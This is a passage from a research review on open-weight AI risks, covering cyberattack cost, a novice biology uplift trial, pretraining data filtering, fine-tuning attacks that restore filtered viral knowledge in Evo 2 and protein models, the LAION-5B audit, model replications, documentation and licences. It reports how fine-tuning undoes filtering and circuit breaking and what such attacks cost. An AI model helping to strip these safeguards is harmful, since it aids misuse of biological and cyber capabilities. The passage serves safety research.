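An attacker may not need the best model. AISI estimated that one run of its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models used for comparison. A cheap model that nobody monitors could be more useful for simple attacks on poorly protected targets than a stronger one whose owner can close the attacker's account. Cheap models also help defenders, especially those Anthropic did not select for early access. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall, and none of these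 tests could settle that.

### From test scores to what novices achieve

Hacking tests measure a model's usefulness fairly directly because the model can carry out most of an attack itself. Written biology tests are a less direct measure because a person has to follow the model's advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group had help from AI models available in mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Although models of that period did well on written biology tests, only 5.2% of the novices with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference well within chance.

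So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The group with AI help also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models may have helped a little with separate steps, but they do not seem to have turned novices into competent laboratory workers.

OpenAI released gpt-oss the same summer. Its study found that the fine-tuned model might slightly raise the biological ability available from open weights. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that a small rise in test scores would have made little practical difference to novices at the time, but it could still have mattered to trained biologists, whom the trial did not include.

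The result is a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026. By April 2026, Epoch AI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 about 11 points above gpt-oss on general ability, and stronger open-weight models have followed. Better models may give clearer advice or detect mistakes that earlier ones missed, and novices may have become better at using them. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the trial with versions of current open-weight models that don't refuse requests.

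## Training data: filtering experiments and audits of published datasets

Developers filter training data to limit the harmful information a model can provide after someone has removed its refusals. They decide separately whether to publish the data, so a company can keep filtered data secret or publish unfiltered data.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. Earlier open studies of filtering had stopped below 2 billion weights. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and used related but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in. Their filter works in four steps:

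1. A language model draws up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. Software checks every training document for these terms. More than 90% of documents pass at this point.
3. A small classifier, a program trained to sort text, reads each document that contains two or more of the terms and estimates how likely it is to be hazardous.
4. The software discards documents that score above a set threshold.

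Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of documents. In a short final stage with more scientific text, they compared this rule, which removed 9.4% of documents, with the full filter, which removed 5%.

A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and on multiple choice they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

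The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

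The result looks weaker when measured by the cost of an attack. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take the 10,000 steps as roughly enough to reverse the filtering, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle. The collection they used for their attacks, together with related tests, cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects a model mainly when the missing material is hard to find elsewhere.

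Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract at hand, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage has little need for the model. That is true of looking up a fact, but a capable model might still help someone combine and apply many passages, which these questions did not test.

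Filtering also seems to work better for some harms than others. Other teams found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Hacking skills are probably hard to filter out too, because many of them overlap with ordinary programming.

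### Stronger methods from 2026

Later experiments support the basic finding but give very different estimates of how much protection filtering adds. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as their stand-in and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared filtering with unlearning, in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to restore the knowledge after whole documents were removed as after unlearning. When individual medical words and phrases were removed instead, the attacker needed 13 times as much as after unlearning.

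In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They set aside the most medical of the removed documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting them. This resembles tamper-resistant training but happens during initial training. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the combination, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to 20 times as many in the largest. General performance changed little, but the models became worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

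The twentyfold increase is less impressive because it starts from such a low base. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on about 20 billion tokens, following the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, and the attacker needed about 0.01% of that. These numbers can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested whether it could answer questions. A model may adapt to the style of medical articles long before it relearns the facts.

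In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid training separate filtered and unfiltered models. Their method steers what a model learns about a sensitive subject into a removable module. Without the module, the model behaves roughly like one trained on filtered data. They tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, and found that the removed abilities were harder to restore than abilities removed by unlearning. A developer could in principle publish the weights without the module and host the complete model for vetted users.

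None of these experiments used a language model close in size to the leading open-weight ones. Thinking Machines wrote in July 2026 that reducing dangerous abilities through the choice of training data was still an open research question.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Developers of models trained on genetic sequences instead of text already rely on filtering. Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA, was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the published model would not help anyone design human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences from viruses and from officially listed dangerous pathogens and toxins. Both models did worse on viruses as a result.

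Genome language models are a hard test of data filtering because the sequences removed from their training data are available in public databases. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became much better at predicting those genomes but only slightly better at predicting the genomes of 12 other viruses. They also tested whether it could recognise mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from about 0.5 to 0.59, while a specialist tool scored 0.8.

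Wei, Che and colleagues found that what Evo 2 learned in fine-tuning carried over easily to closely related viruses but poorly to more distant ones (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, 2025). An AI engineer with no background in biology later repeated the work of Black and colleagues with the help of a coding agent (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*).

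In the best-controlled experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, so they could measure how much ability the filter removed and when fine-tuning restored it.

| Study | Model | Cost of the attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion weights | Not stated | Partial recovery, well below a specialist tool |
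| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion weights | About 29 chip-hours | Correlation with measured effects of mutations rose from 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Righetti and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion weights | About $760 and one weekend | Clear gain on the viruses used in fine-tuning, but the gain on others could be chance |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models, up to 3 billion weights | Under $80 | Full recovery on average in both abilities they tried to restore |

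The study by Maiwald and colleagues also gives the best reason for optimism. As their models grew, the filtered ones improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral mutations, but only about a third as much on viral ones. Restoring the lost ability also took more computing in larger models, and the researchers think the cost could become an obstacle at much larger sizes. But it was only $80 at 3 billion weights, so it would have to rise a great deal to stop a determined group.

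These tests all measure how well a model predicts sequences or the effects of mutations, not whether it would help anyone cause harm. Righetti and colleagues think the fine-tuned Evo 2 adds little danger, because other public models already do better at relevant tasks.

### What the LAION-5B audit found

When developers publish their data, outsiders can look for material that the developers missed. The best-known case is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. It lists more than 5 billion links to images on the web, with captions, and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included 3,226 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Child-protection specialists confirmed about 1,000 of the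 images.

Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not look through the collection himself. He narrowed the search using scores LAION had published, which estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe. Software then compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. The search probably undercounted the abuse images, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints mainly catch images that investigators have already identified.

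LAION withdrew the dataset the same month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of lists from child-protection organisations. The withdrawal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on the images.

The suspected links made up less than one in a million, so an auditor who inspected a random sample of 10,000 images would almost certainly have found none. Finding them required the full list. Audits of text have also exposed problems with filters. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a public collection of web text used to train many language models, and found that its word-based filter had disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups.

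### Why weights cannot replace the data

Nobody could have done Thiel's audit with Stable Diffusion's weights alone. Training blends the influence of all the examples into one set of numbers, and the weights don't record where each example came from. They are also far too small to store all the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* models each take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while their 550 billion training tokens would take up about 2,200 gigabytes at roughly four bytes per token. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce training passages, especially ones that appeared many times, but failing to extract a passage does not show that it was absent from the training data.

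Auditors can also draw the wrong conclusion about training data from a model's abilities. Evo 2's developers left human viruses out of its training data, but Wei and colleagues found that they could use the model's internal activity, without any fine-tuning, to predict the effects of mutations in those viruses about as well as a model trained without filtering. Someone with only the weights might have concluded that the training data included the viruses. An image model can similarly combine things it learned from separate pictures.

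Outsiders need the training data, or controlled access to it, to check a company's claim that it filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it or how they judged the result. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that when a biological dataset is inaccessible, outsiders cannot easily tell what a model trained on it might be able to do.

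### Whether publishing the data helps undo the filter

Openness about data may conflict with filtering, because an attacker could use a published corpus to work out what is missing from it:

Removed material = original collection − published collection

If the original collection is public, as large web collections often are, people can compare it with the filtered dataset to find the hazardous documents that the filter removed. A published filter also lets people identify these documents by running it on the original collection. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but held back the documents they had removed. Withholding the documents offers limited protection if other people can obtain both the original text and the filter.

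An attacker might not gain much from the rejected documents, however. The blunt version of the *Deep Ignorance* filter rejected one document in twelve for containing two listed terms, so many of the rejected documents must be harmless. A more accurate filter would reject a smaller and more dangerous set, which would strengthen the case for keeping the filter private.

When LAION released its cleaned dataset, anyone with an old copy could compare the two to find the links LAION had removed. LAION said the versions differed by tens of millions of links, most of them to harmless images, so the comparison would not reveal which ones led to abuse material.

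So far this is all reasoning, since none of the fine-tuning experiments compared attackers who had a published filter or filtered corpus with attackers who did not. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) reports that Evo 2's developers published their filtered training data along with the weights and code. The attacks on Evo 2 depended on viral sequences from other public sources and do not show whether publishing the filtered data made them easier.

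The weekend experiment is the closest thing to a measurement. Black and colleagues had deliberately withheld their set of viral genomes, but the coding agent put together a similar one from public sources, so withholding it provided little protection. The engineer benefited from fine-tuning code for Evo 2 that another team had published since the original study, so in this case published code may have helped more than published data would have. One experiment by one skilled engineer can't show how much either contributed. It also used sequences that scientists had already collected and labelled, whereas assembling hazardous knowledge from scattered texts could take far more expert work.

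Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue for restricting access to the most dangerous biological data. They sort biological data into five levels, from the lowest, which covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions, to the highest, which covers experimental data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Access rules would apply mainly to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak. They argue that publishing models would be less worrying if attackers could not get the data they need for fine-tuning.

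Maiwald and colleagues provide some support for controls on data. When they excluded certain viral families from training, the models mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on others, so models seem to need data about a virus to become good at predicting it. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and spread, without the experimental data that the researchers most want to protect. If models can learn enough from public sequences, controls on new data will achieve less.

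With ordinary web text, the main risk seems to be the filter, since an accurate one would save an attacker the work of assembling a specialised dataset. A developer could publish the filtered text and the filter's error rates but let only vetted auditors see the filter and the documents it rejected.

### Legal obstacles and partial access

Companies rarely give safety as their only reason for keeping training data private. Copyright law may let a company train on a text without letting it distribute copies, and licences bought from publishers usually forbid redistribution. Publishing a dataset also helps copyright holders find grounds to sue. Privacy is another reason, because web text contains names, addresses and medical details, and a developer that publishes them in a single file cannot take them back.

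Apertus, a family of fully open Swiss models, shows that a developer can work within these limits. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that anyone can download all the training datasets and check a public list of their versions and licences. The team excluded material with restrictive licences. It also excluded web pages whose owners had asked for them not to be collected, even if the copies were made before the request. For the first version of Apertus, it also removed personally identifiable information, which protects people's privacy and makes the dataset safer to share.

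The restrictions may make models less capable. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in ability, though differences in funding and computing power could explain much of the gap.

Publishing a summary of the training data avoids most of these legal problems. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one, and the Apertus team followed the official template for its first release. If a summary names the main sources, people can check whether a model was trained on LAION-5B, which became important after Thiel published his findings, but a summary would not have helped him find the links.

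The Allen Institute for AI offers a search tool called OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training text that match a model's answer word for word. A company that keeps its training data private could offer a similar tool that returns only counts or short extracts. Users would have to trust that the index was complete, and the company would need to limit searches to stop people from using the tool to collect hazardous documents or personal details.

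Secure research environments allow closer inspection. Approved researchers send their code to the data and receive only results that pass a check. Bloomfield and colleagues propose this for sensitive biological data and point to OpenSAFELY, which already handles English health records this way. An auditor could run a fingerprint check like Thiel's in such an environment without the company publishing any of the data. An independent party would still have to confirm that the data in the environment were the same data the company had used for training.

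## Code and documentation: replications and surveys of what developers disclose

A developer that withholds its data or weights may still publish a paper on how it made the model, and sometimes the code. Other people can use these to try to build their own version. Their attempts are the best evidence of how much of a model's ability can be reproduced from published methods, because anyone can compare a copy with the original.

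### Two student copies of GPT-2

When OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019, it published the weights of only the smallest version. It released the larger versions in stages, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November. It also withheld the training code and the training text, which it had gathered from web pages linked on Reddit.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had trained a model the same size as OpenAI's largest GPT-2 by early June 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google donated most of the computing power, including about a week on a cluster that Leahy considered more powerful than OpenAI's. He had to guess at details missing from OpenAI's paper, such as how OpenAI joined documents and how it changed the learning rate during training.

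OpenAI helped Leahy measure the result. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

Perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Leahy published these scores in his *Addendum* (2019):

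| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Passages from novels (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Newspaper articles (PTB) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his copy of GPT-2 wrote even as well as the smallest version, which was already public. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he decided not to publish the weights, partly because someone could have used them as an easy starting point for a better model.

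Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 that August, though neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of their test datasets. The students rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links. Google again donated the cloud computing for training, which the students estimated at about $50,000. They published both the dataset and the weights while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

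Both projects had OpenAI's paper and enough hardware. The Brown students also had working training code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and they kept most of its settings. The code probably supplied much of what Leahy had to guess, although two projects by different people are not a controlled comparison. Grover's developers had withheld the weights of their own largest models, but the code they released still helped others copy OpenAI's model.

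OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought these copies had made it pointless for OpenAI to withhold the weights. This was true for teams with $50,000 or a generous sponsor, but everyone else lacked a comparable model until the Brown students published their weights. The episode is strong evidence that withholding weights delays capable teams only briefly when the method is public and training is fairly cheap. It is weaker evidence about today's leading models, which cost thousands of times more to develop.

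### Copying DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 learned largely by attempting problems whose answers software could check. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the training code compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

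Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek also made smaller "distilled" models by fine-tuning existing models on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them reasoning problems with solutions generated by R1. It kept those examples, its training code and many of its settings private.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many attempts to reproduce the model in the roughly 100 days after its release. The table compares DeepSeek's distilled model with three of these reproductions by the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests. All four started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights.

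| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0% | Not given |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the first three models are effectively tied. Light-R1's developers matched DeepSeek with about a tenth as many examples by concentrating on problems that weaker models usually got wrong. LIMO's developers used 817 carefully chosen examples and matched DeepSeek on the easier test but not the harder one.

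These results are limited evidence of how much DeepSeek's paper helped, because the copies were trained using R1 itself. The AM and Light-R1 teams trained their models on solutions that R1 wrote, and LIMO's team drew on R1 and other sources. A group that could run R1, or see its full reasoning through an API, could have done much the same without the paper. All of the copies also depended on Alibaba's published weights.

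Some of the reported successes may be inflated too. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes OpenThinker-32B as beating R1 on MATH-500 with 14% of the training data. The comparison is probably with the distilled model, since OpenThinker's dataset had 114,000 examples, about 14% of the 800,000 used for distillation. But Zhang and colleagues report that several public datasets, including OpenThinker's, contained some MATH-500 questions. Of the projects whose datasets they describe, only Light-R1 and LIMO reported properly removing test questions.

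Training a model through trial and reward, without R1's solutions, would test the paper better. Hugging Face set out to do this as part of a plan to reproduce all of DeepSeek's training. The *Open-R1* announcement listed what Hugging Face would have to work out, including how DeepSeek had chosen its data and which settings worked best for models of different sizes. The first of the project's three stages was to reproduce a distilled model. According to the *OpenR1-Distill-7B* page, Hugging Face's 7-billion-weight model, trained on 350,000 solutions written by R1, replicates the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's model of that size. The later stages, which use rewards, depend more on the paper. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the best design for the rewards and the learning algorithm remained underexplored, even though DeepSeek had published its general approach.

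The R1 copies are good evidence that publishing weights spreads capabilities, because other developers can train their own models on the released model's answers. They are only moderate evidence that the paper spread them too. Developers learned from the paper which approach had worked, which probably saved them many failed experiments, but nobody has measured how many.

### Code for making a model and code for running one

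Training code lowers the cost of making a model. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, estimated that OpenAI's original GPT-2 run had cost about $43,000. With his public training code, Karpathy could train a slightly better model in about three hours for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 each year. Many of the latest improvements came from another public project, but part of the saving came from newer chips rather than code.

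If costs kept falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in five years. Small models may be a poor guide to large ones, and a copy of a five-year-old model would probably add little risk by then. Still, the calculation shows why withholding weights can't be a permanent barrier once the method is public.

Inference code lowers the cost of running a model that someone already has. For example, on 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software behind its own hosted service, to help others run models faster and at lower cost, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). One of its techniques is speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together instead of writing them one at a time.

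In December, DeepSeek added the production code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. The release covers calculations on the chips, communication between them, memory and scheduling, under a permissive licence. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Other users probably won't get the same speed from the code alone, because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the incoming text. This is common when many requests share the same opening, but less likely for someone with a few unrelated tasks.

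The figures also describe what one user experiences, whereas cost depends on how many answers the hardware can produce at once:

Cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ tokens generated per hour

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and generates 2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $10. Code that doubles the output cuts that to $5. The saving is the same for a hospital, a safety researcher and a criminal. An attacker who halved the cost of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox could make twice as many attempts for the same money.

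The marginal risk is smaller than this suggests, because free software for running models already exists. DeepInfer adds only its efficiency gain over that software, which is probably larger on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's because fewer outside programmers have written software for Huawei's. It would help someone train a new model only by making it cheaper to generate training examples with an existing one.

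Inference code can make outside safety tests more accurate. With the October release, DeepSeek published a component that prepares requests and processes answers the same way its own service does. Evaluators who set up a model badly can underestimate it, as Japan's AI Safety Institute did in its first tests of GLM-5.3. Official code would give testers a setup that the developer knows to work, though it would not prevent every such mistake.

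### What model cards leave out

A person who downloads a model often has only its documentation to go on. In the largest early study of this documentation, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most of the heavily downloaded models had cards, but how informative they were varied widely. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, even though users most need to know a model's limits and test results before relying on it.

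The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were poor or missing, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. This suggests that people notice documentation when they choose a model. Finding out whether the cards also led people to use the models more safely would require tracking what users did after reading them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

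A more recent survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, rather than individual cards, on 100 indicators worth one point each. Each indicator specifies a piece of information, such as the size of the training data, and what a company must disclose about it to earn the point. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its release, and its use and effects after release.

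The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, the researchers compiled reports from public information, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. They then scored the reports and invited the companies to clarify their practices or disclose more.

The table lists the five companies whose leading models had open weights, with scores from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and from Wan and colleagues. Meta's score is an estimate from published group averages.

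| Company | Model | Who prepared the report | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | Low 30s |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 |

The open-weight companies scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, both overall and in each of the three areas, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30, while the published averages imply a mean of about 35 for the closed companies. The companies behind the best-known open-weight models therefore release their weights but tend to disclose slightly less than a typical closed developer.

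R1 scored only 32, although its paper prompted many replications. The index covers much more than training methods, including data sources, labour, energy and what happens after release. A developer can explain an important technique well and still not give users basic facts about the model.

Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores may partly reflect a lack of cooperation. This possibility matters when judging the companies' attitudes, but much less to people who download their models, because they cannot use information that a company has not made public.

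The average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter. Some companies also disclosed less. Meta's score fell by 29 points, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University (2025). Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

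Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but they often gave too little detail about the methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Wan and colleagues don't expect market pressure to fix many of these gaps.

### Safety reporting by open-weight developers

Counts of safety documents are less informative about open-weight developers than the transparency index. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which are plans for managing risks as a company's models become more capable. The figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show what share of open-weight developers have a framework. A company can also publish a framework without testing a particular model or reporting the results.

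Some developers have done more. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both fine-tuned their open-weight models to look for worst-case abilities and published their conclusions. Z.ai helped Tse and colleagues write a risk framework for open-weight models, which came out in November 2026, about three months after the company released GLM-5.3. These developers are among the more conscientious, so most others may not do the same.

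The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the full weights of a green-zone model if they also provide documentation and monitor for problems after release. A yellow-zone model needs restricted or staged access, and developers should suspend the release of a red-zone model. The assessment must cover both the released model and versions that other people might make by fine-tuning it.

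Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, and whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer. A business running the weights on its own servers needs this information because it has to provide any monitoring itself.

A count of frameworks would be more useful alongside a count of developers that had tested their models with refusals removed.

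### Informing users without spreading methods

Documentation is especially important for open-weight models, because their publishers can't recall them if a fault appears. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may depend on the same few base models, so one undisclosed flaw in a base model can cause failures in every application built on it. With good documentation, a hospital or software company can rule out an unsuitable use before it builds anything.

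There is little direct evidence that documentation prevents accidents in practice. The surveys establish what developers disclose, and the study of 42 improved model cards measured downloads, but none of them measured accidents avoided. Documentation becomes outdated when a user fine-tunes the model. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's data, training or tools, and businesses that adapt a model would need to do the same.

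There is firmer evidence that publishing methods spreads ability, because people have built copies and measured them. But the information that most helps someone copy a model is usually different from the information that protects its users. The Brown students benefited from training code and settings, while a business deploying a model needs to know where it fails, what it was tested for and how easily its refusals can be removed. A developer worried about spreading a new technique could publish the information that protects users in full and delay the training details.

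Some documentation that helps researchers could also help people misuse models. DeepSeek's R1 paper described a training method that others wanted to copy, and Tse and colleagues cite the same paper for evidence that better reasoning makes misuse more practical when a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Full details of a test for dangerous abilities could also help an attacker practise. In such cases, a developer could give the details to vetted evaluators and publish the results, as long as the evaluators were free to report that the developer's account was wrong.

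## Licence terms and hosting rules: what they forbid and whether they hold

A developer that publishes weights can attach legal conditions to their use, and a website that hosts the files can take them down. Neither measure changes what the model can do. Licences depend on people choosing to obey them, and takedowns only make the files harder to get.

### The main types of licence

Permissive licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell a work for any purpose, as long as every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 is similar, but it also grants patent rights and requires anyone who distributes altered files to mark them as changed.

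Neither licence limits what people do with a model, and a developer can't easily add limits separately. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution. If a developer forbids some uses on a separate web page, those restrictions conflict with that grant, and the licence often overrides them. For example, Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but forbids some uses on its website.

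Meta's own licence for Llama lets most people use and adapt the models for free, even in commercial products, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission. Anyone who passes on the model must include a copy of the agreement. The licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy, which forbids uses such as fraud, malicious software and military applications. People who break the agreement can lose the right to use the model.

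BLOOM's licence is a responsible AI licence, or RAIL. The designers of these licences wanted people to share models freely but not use them for particular harms. BLOOM's licence doesn't limit the size of companies that can use the model. Among other things, it forbids spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice, and profiling people to predict crimes. Its most important clause requires anyone who distributes BLOOM, or a model derived from it, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient.

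A model can also fall under more than one set of terms. DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence, but Chae and colleagues note that the terms of the base models still apply. A version built on Llama is therefore also subject to Meta's restrictions.

### How many models restrict use

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 425 had an explicit licence, most often Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63). Only 106 (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy.

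That count leaves out Qwen models, because neither their model cards nor their licences mention Alibaba's policy for them. They made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the share to about 40%. The researchers were right to exclude them, since someone could download a Qwen model and read all its documents without learning that the policy exists.

A much larger survey gives a similar figure. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 1.6 million models in April 2025. Of the about 605,000 that stated a licence, 62.8% had a permissive licence and 19.0% had one written for machine learning, the type that usually restricts use.

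### What happens to the terms when people adapt a model

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares models on Hugging Face with versions that other people fine-tuned from them. It reports that the licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 such pairs, mostly from restrictive company licences towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires people to pass on a copy of the terms, yet adapted versions with a new licence most often carried Apache 2.0 or MIT.

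Someone who relabels a Gemma model can't give away rights that Google kept. But the next user sees "Apache 2.0" and has no reason to look for the original restrictions. The study relies on the labels uploaders chose, so it can't show how many people broke the original terms, or whether people complied in the 85% of cases where the label stayed the same.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced about 7,000 popular models into software projects on GitHub. They checked that each project's code loaded the model, then compared the project's licence with the model's. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% had conflicting licences. Projects using a model with a machine-learning licence kept that type of licence only 0.4% of the time.

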